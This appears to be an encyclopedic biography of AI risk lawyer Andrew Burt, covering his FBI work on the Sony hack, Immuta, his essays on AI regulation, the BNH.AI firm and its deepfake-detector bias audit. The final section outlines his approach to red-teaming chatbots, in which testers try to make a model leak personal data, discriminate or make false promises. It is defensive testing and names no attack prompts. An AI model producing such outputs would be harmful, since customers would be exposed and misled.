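# Andrew Burt: from FBI cyber adviser to AI risk lawyer

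## Journalism, Yale Law School and the FBI

Andrew Burt is an American lawyer who specialises in the legal risks of artificial intelligence. He is co-founder and chief executive of LuminosAI, which sells software for testing AI systems against legal requirements. He also advises ZwillGen, the law firm that bought his practice at the end of 2024. Earlier he worked as a reporter, advised the head of the FBI's Cyber Division and became chief legal officer of Immuta, whose software controls access to data. Most public information about his career comes from biographies that he or his employers supplied, and from investors in his company.

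| Dates | Position |
|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Reporter, *U.S. News & World Report* |
| 2014 | Law degree (J.D.), Yale Law School |
| 2015 or earlier, to 2025 or later | Visiting fellow, Information Society Project, Yale Law School |
| Between 2014 and 2016 | Special adviser for policy to the head of the FBI Cyber Division |
| December 2016 to about 2022 | Immuta: chief privacy officer and legal engineer, later chief legal officer |
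| By 2021, to 2024 | Co-founder and managing partner, BNH.AI, a law firm for AI risk later renamed Luminos.Law |
| 2026 | Co-founder and chief executive, LuminosAI; legal adviser, ZwillGen |

Several of these dates are approximate. The start date at Immuta comes from Comparably's *Andrew Burt*, a profile on a site that collects employees' ratings of companies. The end date is that date plus the six years he spent there according to ZwillGen's *Andrew Burt*, the biography on the law firm's website. *Meet LuminosAI*, by M13, a venture capital firm that invested in LuminosAI, says Burt left Immuta in 2019 to start the law firm BNH.AI. But a 2021 biography on the legal news site Practice Source lists him as both managing partner of BNH.AI and chief legal officer of Immuta, so he probably held both jobs for a while.

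### Liability and governance

Legal liability is a company's exposure to lawsuits, fines or regulators' orders because of what it or its systems do. In an interview that Practice Source excerpted, Burt said companies can already incur liability for AI under a whole range of existing laws, with or without new regulation. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model places qualified women below men with similar records. American law against discrimination in hiring applies whether a manager or a model ranks the applicants, so those rejected may have grounds to sue, even if nobody at the company intended the result or knew of it. Existing laws can also apply to models that help decide who gets a loan, which patients need attention or what price a customer sees.

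AI governance is the set of rules, reviews, tests and records by which an organisation decides which AI systems it may use and how. The employer in the example might begin with a rule that a lawyer must approve any hiring tool before it is used. Someone would then compare the model's rankings of men and women, record the result and who accepted it, and repeat the test when the model changed. Good governance should catch the problem before an applicant does. The term is used loosely. Burt told M13 that many companies sell AI governance and few can define it, though he sells a competing product.

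### Reporter and law student

Burt earned a bachelor's degree at McGill University in Montreal, with first-class honours according to the Alliance for Innovative Regulation's biography, *Andrew Burt*. He then worked in journalism early in his career, according to the trade publication SiliconANGLE (2017). The best evidence for this is the publisher's description of his first book in NetGalley's *American Hysteria* (2015), which describes him as a former reporter for *U.S. News & World Report* with articles in *Slate*, *Politico* and *The Atlantic*. The biographies don't include the dates of the reporting job or what he covered.

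Burt earned his law degree from Yale in 2014 and has since been admitted to the bar in the District of Columbia, Virginia and New York. ZwillGen also lists a professional certificate in handling cyber incidents, which is unusual for a lawyer but fits the job he took after law school.

Burt has remained affiliated with Yale as a visiting fellow at the Information Society Project, a law school research centre that studies how law and new technology affect each other, on subjects such as online speech, privacy and access to knowledge. The earliest known mention of the fellowship is the NetGalley listing of May 2015. The latest is ZwillGen's undated biography, which must have been written after the sale of his firm at the end of 2024, so he has used the title for about a decade. The fellowship is not a faculty post, and his biographies do not describe any research he did under it.

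### *American Hysteria*

Burt's book, *American Hysteria: The Untold Story of Mass Political Extremism in the United States*, came out in May 2015. He wrote in a post for Balkinization (2015), a blog on constitutional law, that he had spent three years on the research, and he must have done much of it as a law student. The book covers five episodes. In the 1790s, some Americans feared that the Illuminati, a Bavarian secret society, were plotting against religion and the young republic. A movement against the Freemasons followed in the 1820s and 1830s. The Red Scare of 1919 and McCarthyism in the 1950s were both campaigns against communists. The fifth episode was a movement to ban Sharia, or Islamic law, from American courtrooms. It was still going on when Burt wrote, and had by then succeeded in nearly one in five states.

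Burt argues that such movements arise when the country's sense of identity is changing, and that groups losing status turn on an imagined enemy within. He distinguishes this from ordinary extremism, which is always present at the margins. Hysteria, in his sense, begins when mainstream politicians take up the fear. It also tends to start from something real. In a 2015 magazine essay, also titled *American Hysteria*, Burt gave the example of McCarthyism. The Soviet Union did have well-trained spies in the United States, but more than 13 million Americans took loyalty oaths, and people came to suspect neighbours and schoolteachers. He thought the anti-Sharia movement was likewise turning legitimate worries about women's rights, free speech and terrorism into a fear of Muslims in general. He advised correcting false claims about Islam each time someone made them, and not dismissing the movement's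 supporters as crazy, because the movement had already achieved more than most people realised.

Simon & Schuster's *American Hysteria* (2015), the distributor's page for the book, carries endorsements from Archbishop Desmond Tutu, a former general counsel of the CIA, a former NATO commander and the Yale law professor Jack Balkin. Publishers choose such quotations, and Balkin founded the centre where Burt was a fellow. An independent review, Ensuing Chapters' *American Hysteria*, was also warm. The blogger admired the research and storytelling, and complained only that some episodes overlapped, the Illuminati with the Masons and the Red Scare with McCarthyism. A reader on NetGalley liked the book too, but thought that Burt's politics had influenced his choice of episodes and that he had passed too quickly over later evidence of communists in the State Department. Under the Balkinization post,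 one commenter asked by what standard a view can be extremist when a large part of the public holds it. The question is more pressing because Burt himself reported that nearly two in three Republicans and one in three Democrats had an unfavourable view of American Muslims in 2014. His definition partly answers it, because if hysteria is fear that has gone mainstream, a view can be both popular and hysterical. But somebody still has to judge when a fear has outgrown the threat behind it, and Burt and his critics disagree about that.

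### The FBI and the Sony attack

After Yale, Burt joined the FBI's Cyber Division, which investigates computer intrusions, as special adviser for policy to its head. The biographies do not name the head. James Trainor took over in August 2015, according to Intelligence Community News' *James Trainor, Jr. named Assistant Director of FBI Cyber Division*, so Burt may have worked for Trainor, a predecessor or both. The 2021 biography on Practice Source adds that he was the division's chief compliance officer and chief privacy officer. Those jobs would have made him responsible for checking that the division followed the law and its own rules, and for how it handled personal information.

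The assignment his biographies mention most often concerns the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. That June, the studio had released a trailer for *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits a talk-show host and his producer to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un. North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protested that distributing the film was an act of war. Sony softened the death scene and moved the release from October to Christmas Day.

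DeSimone and Horton (2017) reconstructed what happened next in *Sony's Nightmare Before Christmas*, a case study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Attackers entered Sony's network in September, using deceptive emails and fake websites to collect employees' passwords, and then looked for weak points and copied data. On November 24, staff arrived to find a threatening image on their screens from a group that called itself the Guardians of Peace. The attackers had also disabled about three thousand computers by erasing the information they need to start. The aim seems to have been damage, since a spy who wanted to stay hidden would have had no reason to do this. Sony took its network offline, and employees went back to old BlackBerry phones and paper cheques. Over the following weeks, the group published unreleased films, Social Security numbers, medical records and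 executives' emails. It claimed to have taken 100 terabytes of data, of which it released about 200 gigabytes.

The FBI blamed the North Korean government. Its statement, published by the Department of Justice as *Update in Sony Investigation*, cited similarities to the code of earlier North Korean malware, internet addresses that the FBI linked to North Korea, and tools like those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources. Some security specialists were unconvinced at the time. Jaime Blasco pointed out that an attacker can fake almost anything online, and Bruce Schneier found it "just weird" that a country would retaliate for a film. The US government held to its conclusion. In 2018, the Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*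 announced that prosecutors had charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean citizen, with taking part in the conspiracy.

In its statement, the FBI praised Sony for reporting the attack within hours and said the two were working closely together. Nusca (2015), in *Sony, FBI weren't on same page during Sony Pictures hack*, gave a less flattering account of the government's response, based on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. In this account, the FBI withheld information from Sony and did not advise the company on how to respond. After the attackers threatened cinemas, their owners asked the Department of Homeland Security for help and received very little. Federal officials told the owners that there was no threat to them, while admitting that they did not know. Cinemas then refused to show the film, Sony delayed it, and the White House felt obliged to defend free expression, each without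 fully consulting the others.

According to SXSW's *Andrew Burt*, a speaker's biography from 2017, Burt was lead author of the FBI's after-action report on the Sony case. An organisation writes such a report after an emergency to review what it did, what went wrong and what it should change. Immuta repeated the claim about Burt when it announced his appointment, and so did the Alliance for Innovative Regulation. These are not separate confirmations, since the wording barely changes and SXSW notes that participants write its programme descriptions themselves. There appears to be no confirmation from the FBI, the press or anyone else outside Burt's own biographies, and no public copy of the report.

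This is no reason to doubt the claim, since agencies often keep internal reviews to themselves and writing one is a plausible task for a policy adviser with a law degree and a reporter's training. But without access to the review, nobody outside the government can tell what Burt concluded about the FBI's conduct, or whether the FBI changed anything as a result. ZwillGen's more recent biography still lists the post of special adviser but omits the Sony report and the compliance and privacy titles.

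Burt's own emphasis has also shifted. Speaking to M13 roughly a decade later, he said he was often "the only lawyer in a room full of data scientists" at the FBI. He called himself the "connective tissue" between the people who built systems and used data and the lawyers and risk staff who had to know the restrictions and how to prevent harm. This account may well be accurate, but it comes from an investor's article promoting a company that sells software to both groups. The biographies from 2017 focus on policy and the Sony report, and do not mention data scientists at the FBI. Burt had left the government for Immuta by February 2017, when SiliconANGLE profiled his new employer.

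## Immuta and the essays on regulating AI

Immuta sells software that controls which data a company's employees can see. The data stays in the company's own databases, and the software applies the company's rules each time someone asks for data. Roberts (2020), in *Intel Capital leads $40M investment in data privacy startup Immuta*, reported that Matthew Carroll, the chief executive, had started Immuta to automate the law, which he thought had fallen behind cloud computing. Carroll gave the example of trucking companies, which collect health and safety information when they recruit drivers. Immuta's software would find that information, separate it from the rest and show it only to authorised people. Immuta's customers then included major banks and a growing number of midsize health care providers. Carroll also planned to offer them an indemnity, a guarantee that the way the software organised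 their data would not expose them to penalties.

### From legal rule to software rule

Suppose many analysts at a hospital group share a database of patient records, and the group's lawyers decide that analysts may use the records only for approved research. Someone first tags every table that contains protected health information, or PHI. The person in charge of data rules then writes a policy like this one from Immuta's *Data Policy Types Reference Guide*: "Limit usage to purpose(s) Research for everyone on data sources tagged PHI."

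An analyst who wants to study why patients return to hospital sets up a project, listing the tables she needs, the colleagues who will work with her and the purpose, research. According to Immuta's *Why Use Purposes?*, an approver reviews all this before the purpose takes effect, and the software records the approval. The analyst must also acknowledge that she will use the data only for that purpose, according to Immuta's *Getting Started*, and query the records with the project's login credentials, according to its *Local Policy Overview*. At each query, the software compares the information it holds about the data with the information it holds about her. It runs her query within the project but refuses her the records if she sends the same query from outside it. If she later adds a colleague or another table, the approver has to approve the purpose again.

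So access depends on what people are doing as well as who they are. An employee might be allowed to see credit card numbers only while investigating fraud. But the software checks only the purpose the analyst declares. Once she has the results, compliance depends on her promise and on the hospital's ability to catch her if she breaks it. The rule also doesn't cover any table that nobody has tagged.

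The labels also need a lawyer's review. In Immuta's example, "Research" includes "Marketing" as a sub-purpose, so anyone working under "Marketing" could use the health data. American health privacy law generally requires a hospital to get a patient's permission before using their records for marketing. The label might cover only harmless studies, but the software cannot check whether it does.

A company can also hide parts of the data from people who have access to it. One method, k-anonymity, hides any combination of details that fewer than *k* people share, because a rare combination might identify someone. The table uses Immuta's example of five people, with *k* set to two.

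| Original record | Rule applied to gender and state together | Separate rules for gender and for state |
|---|---|---|
| Female, Ohio | Hidden, hidden | Female, hidden |
| Female, Florida | Female, Florida | Female, Florida |
| Female, Florida | Female, Florida | Female, Florida |
| Female, Arkansas | Hidden, hidden | Female, hidden |
| Male, Florida | Hidden, hidden | Hidden, Florida |

With separate rules, the last person's gender is the only one missing, so a reader who knows how the method works can guess that he is a man from Florida. Immuta warns customers that separate rules do not guarantee anonymity for the combined data. A privacy law that forbids identifying people usually won't specify what *k* should be or which columns belong together, so someone who understands both the law and the data has to decide.

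These guides date from 2022 or later, when Burt was leaving Immuta or had already left, and they don't show which features his team designed. The general approach is not unique to Immuta. *Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at LinkedIn that also takes rules about kinds of data and purposes of use and translates them into restricted views of the underlying tables.

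### The legal engineering team

Burt's first title at Immuta was chief privacy officer and legal engineer. Immuta uses the term "legal engineering" for lawyers working with engineers to turn legal requirements into rules that software applies. Burt founded and led the legal engineering team, according to ZwillGen. An early announcement by Immuta named two other members, Daniel Wu and Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, an expert on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Burt later became chief legal officer and continued to lead the team.

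He held that post while also running BNH.AI, which Immuta incubated, according to biographies published by the Alliance for Innovative Regulation and the legal website Lawfare. M13 gives 2019 as his departure date, but that may be when he began work on the law firm.

### "Leave A.I. Alone"

While at Immuta, Burt also wrote about how governments should regulate AI. *The New York Times* published his best-known piece on the subject, the opinion essay *Leave A.I. Alone*, in January 2018. The month before, members of Congress had introduced the Future of A.I. Act, which would have created a committee to advise on the technology. The New York City Council had also approved a task force to examine the city's own automated decisions. Burt thought the push for broad legislation was premature. Neither measure would have restricted what companies did with AI, so he was mainly objecting to the laws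 that might follow.

Burt began with the definition of AI. He wrote that even experts could not agree on one, and that people often used the term for any software that did what humans used to do. He expected a law about such a loose collection of technologies to be bad. A sympathetic blog post, DataDataData's *What is the risk of AI?* (2018), agreed that many critics were attacking a phantom made up of very different technologies.

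A reply on the website Futurelab argued that the consequences matter more than the definition. In its example, a toaster that decides how long to burn bread needs less supervision than a car that may have to choose between its passengers and a pedestrian. It also argued that since society regulates people with speed limits and building codes because they don't always act intelligently, it should regulate machines that make similar decisions. Burt could answer that speed limits and building codes are separate laws for separate activities, which is what he was asking for.

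Burt's favourite example, SR 11-7, is harder to reconcile with his worry about definitions. This 2011 Federal Reserve guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models defined a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. That definition covers a great many technologies, so the guidance called for more rigour where a model's failure would do more damage. A general AI law could do the same.

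### What the credit law did

Burt then described how lenders in the 1960s and 1970s began to use statistical models and large computerised databases to decide who got credit. The public was alarmed, and in 1970 Senator Sam Ervin predicted that the country would eventually need an agency to regulate computers. Congress instead passed laws aimed at particular problems. Burt's example was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which he said was meant to reduce discrimination against minority groups and help consumers understand the models. Thanks to the act, he wrote, people who disliked their credit score could at least learn how to improve it.

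This account combines several years of lawmaking. The U.S. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974) dealt only with discrimination by sex or marital status. Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*. The duty to explain a refusal also came later. Rohner recounted in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1979) that the Federal Reserve's first regulation under the act, from 1975, required lenders to give reasons to rejected applicants who asked. The 1976 amendments turned this into a statutory right to specific reasons, which took effect on March 23, 1977.

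Even then, lenders explaining a refusal did not have to tell applicants how to improve a score. In one early case, Exxon told an unmarried woman only that a credit bureau had "little or no definitive information" about her established credit. The court found this inadequate, though Rohner noted that a lender could comply with the newer regulation by ticking a box marked "no credit file."

The amended law still supports Burt in one respect, because it includes a rule written for statistical models. A lender's scoring system could take age into account if it was statistically sound, but it could not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Rohner also thought there were few lawsuits partly because lenders knew from the detailed regulation and the approved application forms what they could ask and how to ask it.

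But few lawsuits can also mean that people have trouble proving discrimination. Some applicants relied on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. None of these claims had succeeded by the time Rohner wrote. One woman dropped her case against a card issuer after an analysis of its applications found no statistically significant evidence of sex bias. The issuer's system may have been fair, but Rohner expected rejected applicants to find the legal test difficult to meet, so a narrow law can address the right problem and still be of little use to the people it protects.

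### Effective challenge

For a more recent example of existing rules that already dealt with algorithms, Burt chose SR 11-7 and its central idea, "effective challenge." This means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) summarised what the guidance asked banks to do. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, the process would go roughly like this:

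1. The developers write down what the model is for. They check that the data is good and relevant, test the model, and document its assumptions and limits well enough for an outsider to follow.
2. People who did not build the model, and who have no stake in its approval, examine the design. They might ask whether the chosen variables make sense and whether published research supports the method.
3. The bank compares predictions with what happened. In back-testing, for example, it runs the model on a period that the developers did not use and counts how many of those borrowers defaulted.
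4. If the errors exceed limits that the bank set in advance, it adjusts, rebuilds or replaces the model. It can also restrict the model's use or rely on it less.
5. The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch, since customers and markets change, and reviews it at least once a year.

The guidance said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to overlook problems, and one who lacks expertise may not see them. Even a capable, independent reviewer is of little use if managers can ignore the findings. These conditions demand more than a lawyer's signature, and much of the guidance would suit a hospital or an employer as well as a bank.

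Burt called SR 11-7 a regulation that the Federal Reserve "enforces," which overstated its legal force. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, described it as non-binding guidance in a 2019 legal opinion, *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*. GAO did find that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so the Federal Reserve should have submitted it to Congress, but this did not make the guidance binding on banks. Banks still had practical reasons to follow it, since it set out what their supervisors expected.

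SR 11-7 also no longer applies. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it with SR 26-2. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of the new guidance, keeps effective challenge and its standards of independence, expertise and influence, but drops the yearly review and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

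The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies say both are "novel and rapidly evolving." OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these kinds. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

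This weakens Burt's claim that existing rules already answer some of AI's hardest problems. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepted that the old framework did not suit large language models but objected that the agencies had removed it without replacing it. It pointed out that SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with a named owner and an independent reviewer. When several AI agents work together, one agent's mistake can become the next one's input. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* was closer to Burt's view, arguing that other regulations on what banks do with AI's output haven't changed. Both views can be true, because a bank that uses a chatbot to turn down loans must still obey the credit laws but no longer has detailed official guidance on how to test the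 chatbot.

Another difficulty, already present in 2018, was that SR 11-7 applied only to banks and was mostly about protecting them from bad decisions, financial losses and damage to their reputations. A model can predict defaults accurately, make the bank money and still treat some applicants unfairly. The Federal Reserve had no equivalent guidance for hospitals or employers. Regulators in each field would have had to write their own version, and Burt did not explain what would make them do it.

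### Broad laws after 2018

Burt wanted governments to regulate AI as separate technologies in separate sectors, an approach he called "destined to be the most effective." The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is instead a single law that applies across most of the economy. But its duties depend heavily on what a system is for, which is partly in line with his advice. The Act has strict requirements for AI in areas such as hiring and credit, and few for most ordinary software. It is a general law that does not treat every kind of AI alike, an option Burt did not consider in his essay.

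In the United States, Congress has struggled to pass a comprehensive law, and M13 names California, Colorado, Utah and Texas among the states that have stepped in. Burt told M13 that Texas's involvement suggested AI was a less partisan issue than privacy. Companies that operate nationally now face different obligations in different states. Burt had warned about poorly designed laws, but he did not discuss this drawback of waiting. His present company sells software to businesses that have to deal with these differences. It is too early to say whether Europe's general law or a set of narrower ones will prevent more harm.

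### Transparency and ethics

Later in 2018, Immuta and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, published *Beyond Explainability*, a white paper that Burt wrote with several colleagues. It extended the approach of SR 11-7 beyond banking. Nobody can fully explain how some machine learning models reach their results, so the paper recommended managing their risks in other ways. It advised companies to document their models, monitor the data going in and the results coming out, and divide responsibility among several "lines of defense," so that the people who build a model are not the only ones who check it. Companies could act on this practical advice without waiting for a new law, but it was voluntary, and a company with weak incentives could skip the expensive parts.

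Burt's view of transparency became more cautious. In "Leave A.I. Alone" he had praised the credit law for helping consumers understand decisions. In "The AI Transparency Paradox" (*Harvard Business Review*, December 2019), he argued that information about a model also creates risks. Attackers can use it to manipulate or copy the model, and it can expose the company to lawsuits. He advised companies to weigh these risks before disclosing anything and to involve lawyers early.

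A data scientist objected within days, in a blog post titled *Is security through obscurity back?* (2019). "Security through obscurity" is the discredited habit of protecting a system by keeping its design secret. The writer had developed a model to detect cancer, and every physician wanted to know why it had flagged a particular patient. Burt's concern about attackers is reasonable, but a doctor needs an explanation to judge whether the model is wrong, and so does a rejected borrower. The risk of lawsuits is a weaker reason for secrecy. If a model discriminates, disclosure may cost the company money because it helps the people the model has harmed.

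In "Ethical Frameworks for AI Aren't Enough," published by the same magazine in November 2020, Burt argued that most of the AI principles companies had adopted were too vague to put into practice. An engineer who reads that AI should be "fair" still doesn't know what to measure or what result is acceptable. Burt wanted companies to adopt specific metrics, and noted that anti-discrimination law already had long-established ways of measuring unfair outcomes. He had made much the same complaint about AI legislation, and there too he preferred existing standards. Such standards are easier to test and harder for a company to reinterpret when a product is late. They are less help with harms that the law has no established way to measure, such as a chatbot encouraging a lonely user to depend on it.

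## The law firm run by lawyers and data scientists

Burt's partner in the law firm was Patrick Hall, a data scientist who had worked on explainable models at the software company H2O.ai. They called the firm BNH.AI, short for "Burt and Hall." According to BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020), it launched officially in Washington on March 19, 2020, after just over a month in operation, and already had a handful of clients. Preparations had probably begun in 2019, since Hall's *Curriculum vitae* dates his work for the firm from that year. Hall's title was principal scientist, according to Global Legal Post's *Immuta chief legal officer co-launches Washington DC-based AI legal boutique*, and like Burt he kept his other job at first.

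Burt believed that lawyers and data scientists needed each other but found each other hard to deal with. In *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence* (Vanian, 2021), he said that lawyers feel intimidated by statistics and data scientists by legal jargon. Hall once told him that lawyers feel productive after sitting in a room and talking, while data scientists feel they have wasted their time if nobody wrote code. But the two professions have to work together on some questions, such as how to divide people into groups for a fairness test.

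### Rule 5.4(b)

Most American states forbid lawyers to own a law firm with non-lawyers, for fear that owners without a lawyer's duties to clients might interfere with legal advice. Rule 5.4(b) in Washington, D.C., allows a non-lawyer to own part of a firm or help manage it if the firm provides only legal services, and if the non-lawyer does professional work that contributes to those services and agrees to follow the lawyers' ethical rules. This let Hall become a partner, though he still could not practise law. *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?* (Hall and Burt, 2022), a presentation for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, included a disclaimer to that effect.

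At the launch, Burt told VentureBeat that Washington was the only place in the country where lawyers and non-lawyers could run a firm together. That soon changed, as Utah began a supervised trial of non-lawyer ownership in August 2020 and Arizona abolished its ban from January 2021. The latter state's programme is broader than Washington's rule because it also admits investors who do no work for the firm. *AI Startup Launches World's First AI-Augmented Law Firm* (Ballou, 2025) reported that the startup Eudia had used Arizona's programme to open its own law firm. Yet in December 2022, Brenda Leong, a partner at BNH.AI, still described Washington as the only US jurisdiction with co-equal ownership, according to *BNH.AI Experts Seek to Demystify AI Vulnerabilities & Risks in Upcoming CLE* (Murph, 2022).

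Washington's Rule 5.4(b) allowed Hall to be an owner with a say in running the firm. A firm doesn't need the rule to employ data scientists. DLA Piper (2024), a large international law firm, also has data scientists, statisticians and software developers on staff, working under its lawyers' supervision.

BNH.AI became Luminos.Law between that December and January 2024. Hall left in 2023, which may explain the change, since the old name included his initial. He now teaches at George Washington University, runs the consultancy HallResearch.ai and sits on the board of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The university's business school appointed him its first Chief AI Officer in November 2025 (GW School of Business, 2025). Leong stayed with Luminos.Law until its sale to ZwillGen. Andrews calls her a co-founder in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*,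 although the original founders were Burt and Hall.

### Advice before the lawsuit

Burt told VentureBeat that clients were coming to the firm before any litigation, to identify possible problems or stop existing ones. He did not rule out representing companies in court. He expected many class actions over AI, because one faulty system can affect large numbers of people, and he thought most would end in settlements.

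Burt sorted AI liability into fairness, privacy and security. A hiring model that ranks women lower is a fairness problem, a chatbot that repeats a customer's medical details is a privacy problem, and a fraud detector that criminals have learned to fool is a security problem. He treated interpretability, the ability to understand why a model produces its results, as relevant to all three, since a company that can't interpret its model will struggle to see what liability it is creating.

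These categories left out some important risks. By 2024, the firm's advice on generative AI also covered copyright and misleading claims about products. A company can often discover a problem without understanding the model, for instance by comparing the model's results for men and women, but it would need to know more to find the cause.

The firm also helped clients prepare for AI failures. In *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Burt and Hall pointed out that the pandemic had changed people's behaviour so much that models trained on older data might stop working. Public and research databases already held at least 1,200 reports of AI incidents, so they urged companies to plan their response in advance. They also published a sample checklist.

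The firm and IQT Labs later studied 169 failures. IQT Labs is part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Brennen and Ashley reported in *AI Assurance* that 95% were unintentional, with causes including poor testing, biased data and people misunderstanding what a tool could do. The sample came from news coverage between 1988 and 2021, so it probably missed many failures, including successful attacks that nobody noticed. Still, the study suggests that a company worried only about hackers would overlook most of the failures that reach the press.

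### The FakeFinder audit

An AI audit systematically examines an AI system against stated criteria. Between July and September 2021, IQT Labs audited FakeFinder, a tool its own staff had built to predict whether a video is a deepfake. The tool used six detection models that others had developed for competitions. The audit covered ethics, the user interface, cybersecurity and bias, and BNH.AI worked on the bias tests. A biased detector could leave some people more exposed to fakes than others. Hall and Burt asked what would happen if a detector worked better for Joe Biden than for Barack Obama.

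In a later post, Brennen and Ashley described the tests. Burt and Hall first advised on a method that would be legally defensible. The videos came from a public Facebook dataset that did not record anyone's race or gender, so the auditors labelled a small subset by eye. Brennen and Ashley acknowledged that these labels might not match how the people in the videos would describe themselves. A face swap also puts one person's face on another's body, and the auditors did not know whose race and gender should count. They tested one model both ways, got similar results and used only the face for the next model.

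BNH.AI tested two of the six models in three ways. It compared how often each model labelled different groups' videos as fake, treating a ratio below 0.8, a threshold borrowed from employment law, as a warning sign. It also compared the models' errors and checked whether differences in their scores were statistically significant. The table shows example results from Hall and Burt's presentation, apparently for the NTech model. A ratio of 1 means both groups had the same rate.

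| Groups compared | Videos labelled fake | Fakes missed | Real videos labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian to white | 1.00 | 0.39 | 6.44 |
| Black to white | 0.82 | 3.49 | 0 |
| South Asian to white | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Women to men | 1.04 | 2.28 | No ratio, as there were no such errors for men |

Only South Asian faces fell below 0.8 in the first test. Brennen and Ashley suspected that the dataset had too few examples. But the model made no errors on South Asian faces, so it must have labelled fewer of those videos fake because fewer of them were fake. Black faces passed the first test even though the model missed about 7% of fakes with Black faces, compared with 2% of those with white faces (these percentages follow from other ratios in the presentation).

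So the first test raised a false alarm and missed a real problem. That test makes more sense in hiring, where being selected is a benefit and there is often no certain answer about who deserved it. A video is either fake or not, so errors are a better measure. BNH.AI measured both, and Hall and Burt rightly concluded that the errors were the main concern.

Brennen and Ashley emphasised that NTech wrongly labelled real videos of East Asian people as fake at 644% of the rate for white people. The underlying rates were only about 3% and 0.5%, and in a small subset they may reflect just a few videos. The results on separate test videos are more worrying. The model's scores for fakes it had caught in those videos differed by about 11% between white and Black faces, and by a similar amount between men and women. The differences on the training videos had been within acceptable limits.

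Brennen and Ashley recommended reducing the bias before anyone used FakeFinder for real decisions. They also recommended testing the other four models and repeating the tests regularly. The wider audit also found that the models had been trained only on face swaps, which users of the tool weren't told.

IQT Labs called this an internal audit because it was examining a colleague's prototype, although it brought in an outside firm for the bias tests. Hall and Burt's definition of an audit requires independent parties. They warned that without clear standards, audits often turn into "tech-washing and marketing exercises." Publishing the method and results helps guard against this because others can check the conclusions. IQT Labs and BNH.AI later also published an audit of the language model RoBERTa, but most of the law firm's work was for private clients and remains confidential.

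### Burt's work with NIST

Burt also contributed to government guidance on AI bias. M13 writes that he "co-authored the US government's AI rulebook" and helped develop the AI Risk Management Framework. Both statements concern the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and technical standards agency. NIST's publication records support a narrower claim.

Burt and Hall wrote NIST Special Publication 1270, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, with four others. It belongs to a series of documents related to the Risk Management Framework, which NIST published separately in January 2023. NIST's record of Tabassi (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, names Elham Tabassi as the only author. Burt may have contributed informally, but neither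 he nor BNH.AI appears in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), which lists those who sent comments. A later companion to the framework on generative AI, Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, lists Hall as an author but not Burt.

"Rulebook" is also too strong a word, since both documents are voluntary. Schwartz and colleagues stated that their document created no legal requirement and offered no legal defence. They argued that companies focus too much on data and algorithms. Bias can also come from institutions, such as an employer whose past hiring favoured men, and from the people who use a system, such as a manager who trusts its ranking too readily.

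The authors added a section on American discrimination law after public commenters asked for one. It explains that courts disagree about how to measure disparate impact. Some require only evidence that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, while others also require the difference to be large enough to matter in practice. The authors also warn that comparing groups can miss discrimination against disabled people. A timed video interview might exclude a qualified applicant with a speech impairment even if disabled applicants as a group do well. The publication doesn't identify who wrote which part, but this section is close to Burt's specialty.

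### Red teaming for liability

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Burt set out his approach in *How to Red Team a Gen AI Model*, published in *Harvard Business Review* on January 4, 2024. He summarised it the same day in ZwillGen's *How to Red Team Generative AI*.

Suppose a bank is preparing a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans. The bank first decides how much testing the chatbot needs. It should test this one more than a chatbot that summarises staff meetings, and Burt recommends outside testers for many of the riskiest systems.

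The team then chooses its "degradation objectives," Burt's term for the harms the testers will try to produce. He selects those most likely to create the greatest liability. ZwillGen's *A Guide to Red Teaming GenAI, Part 1* (2024) recommends drawing up this list with lawyers, data scientists, project managers, purchasing staff and the people who will use the system. The bank's list might include revealing personal information, treating customers differently by race and making false promises about a loan. In a less obvious example from the guide, some companies tell users that a chatbot doesn't have their location, but it can still direct them to the nearest McDonald's. This could violate privacy law and make the company's statement deceptive.

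Testers try to produce these harms both by hand and with automated tools. A person can follow up on a strange answer, and software can repeat many more tests after each change. The team records everything in a standard form so the engineers can understand what went wrong. Lawyers direct the work so that legal privilege may protect the results.

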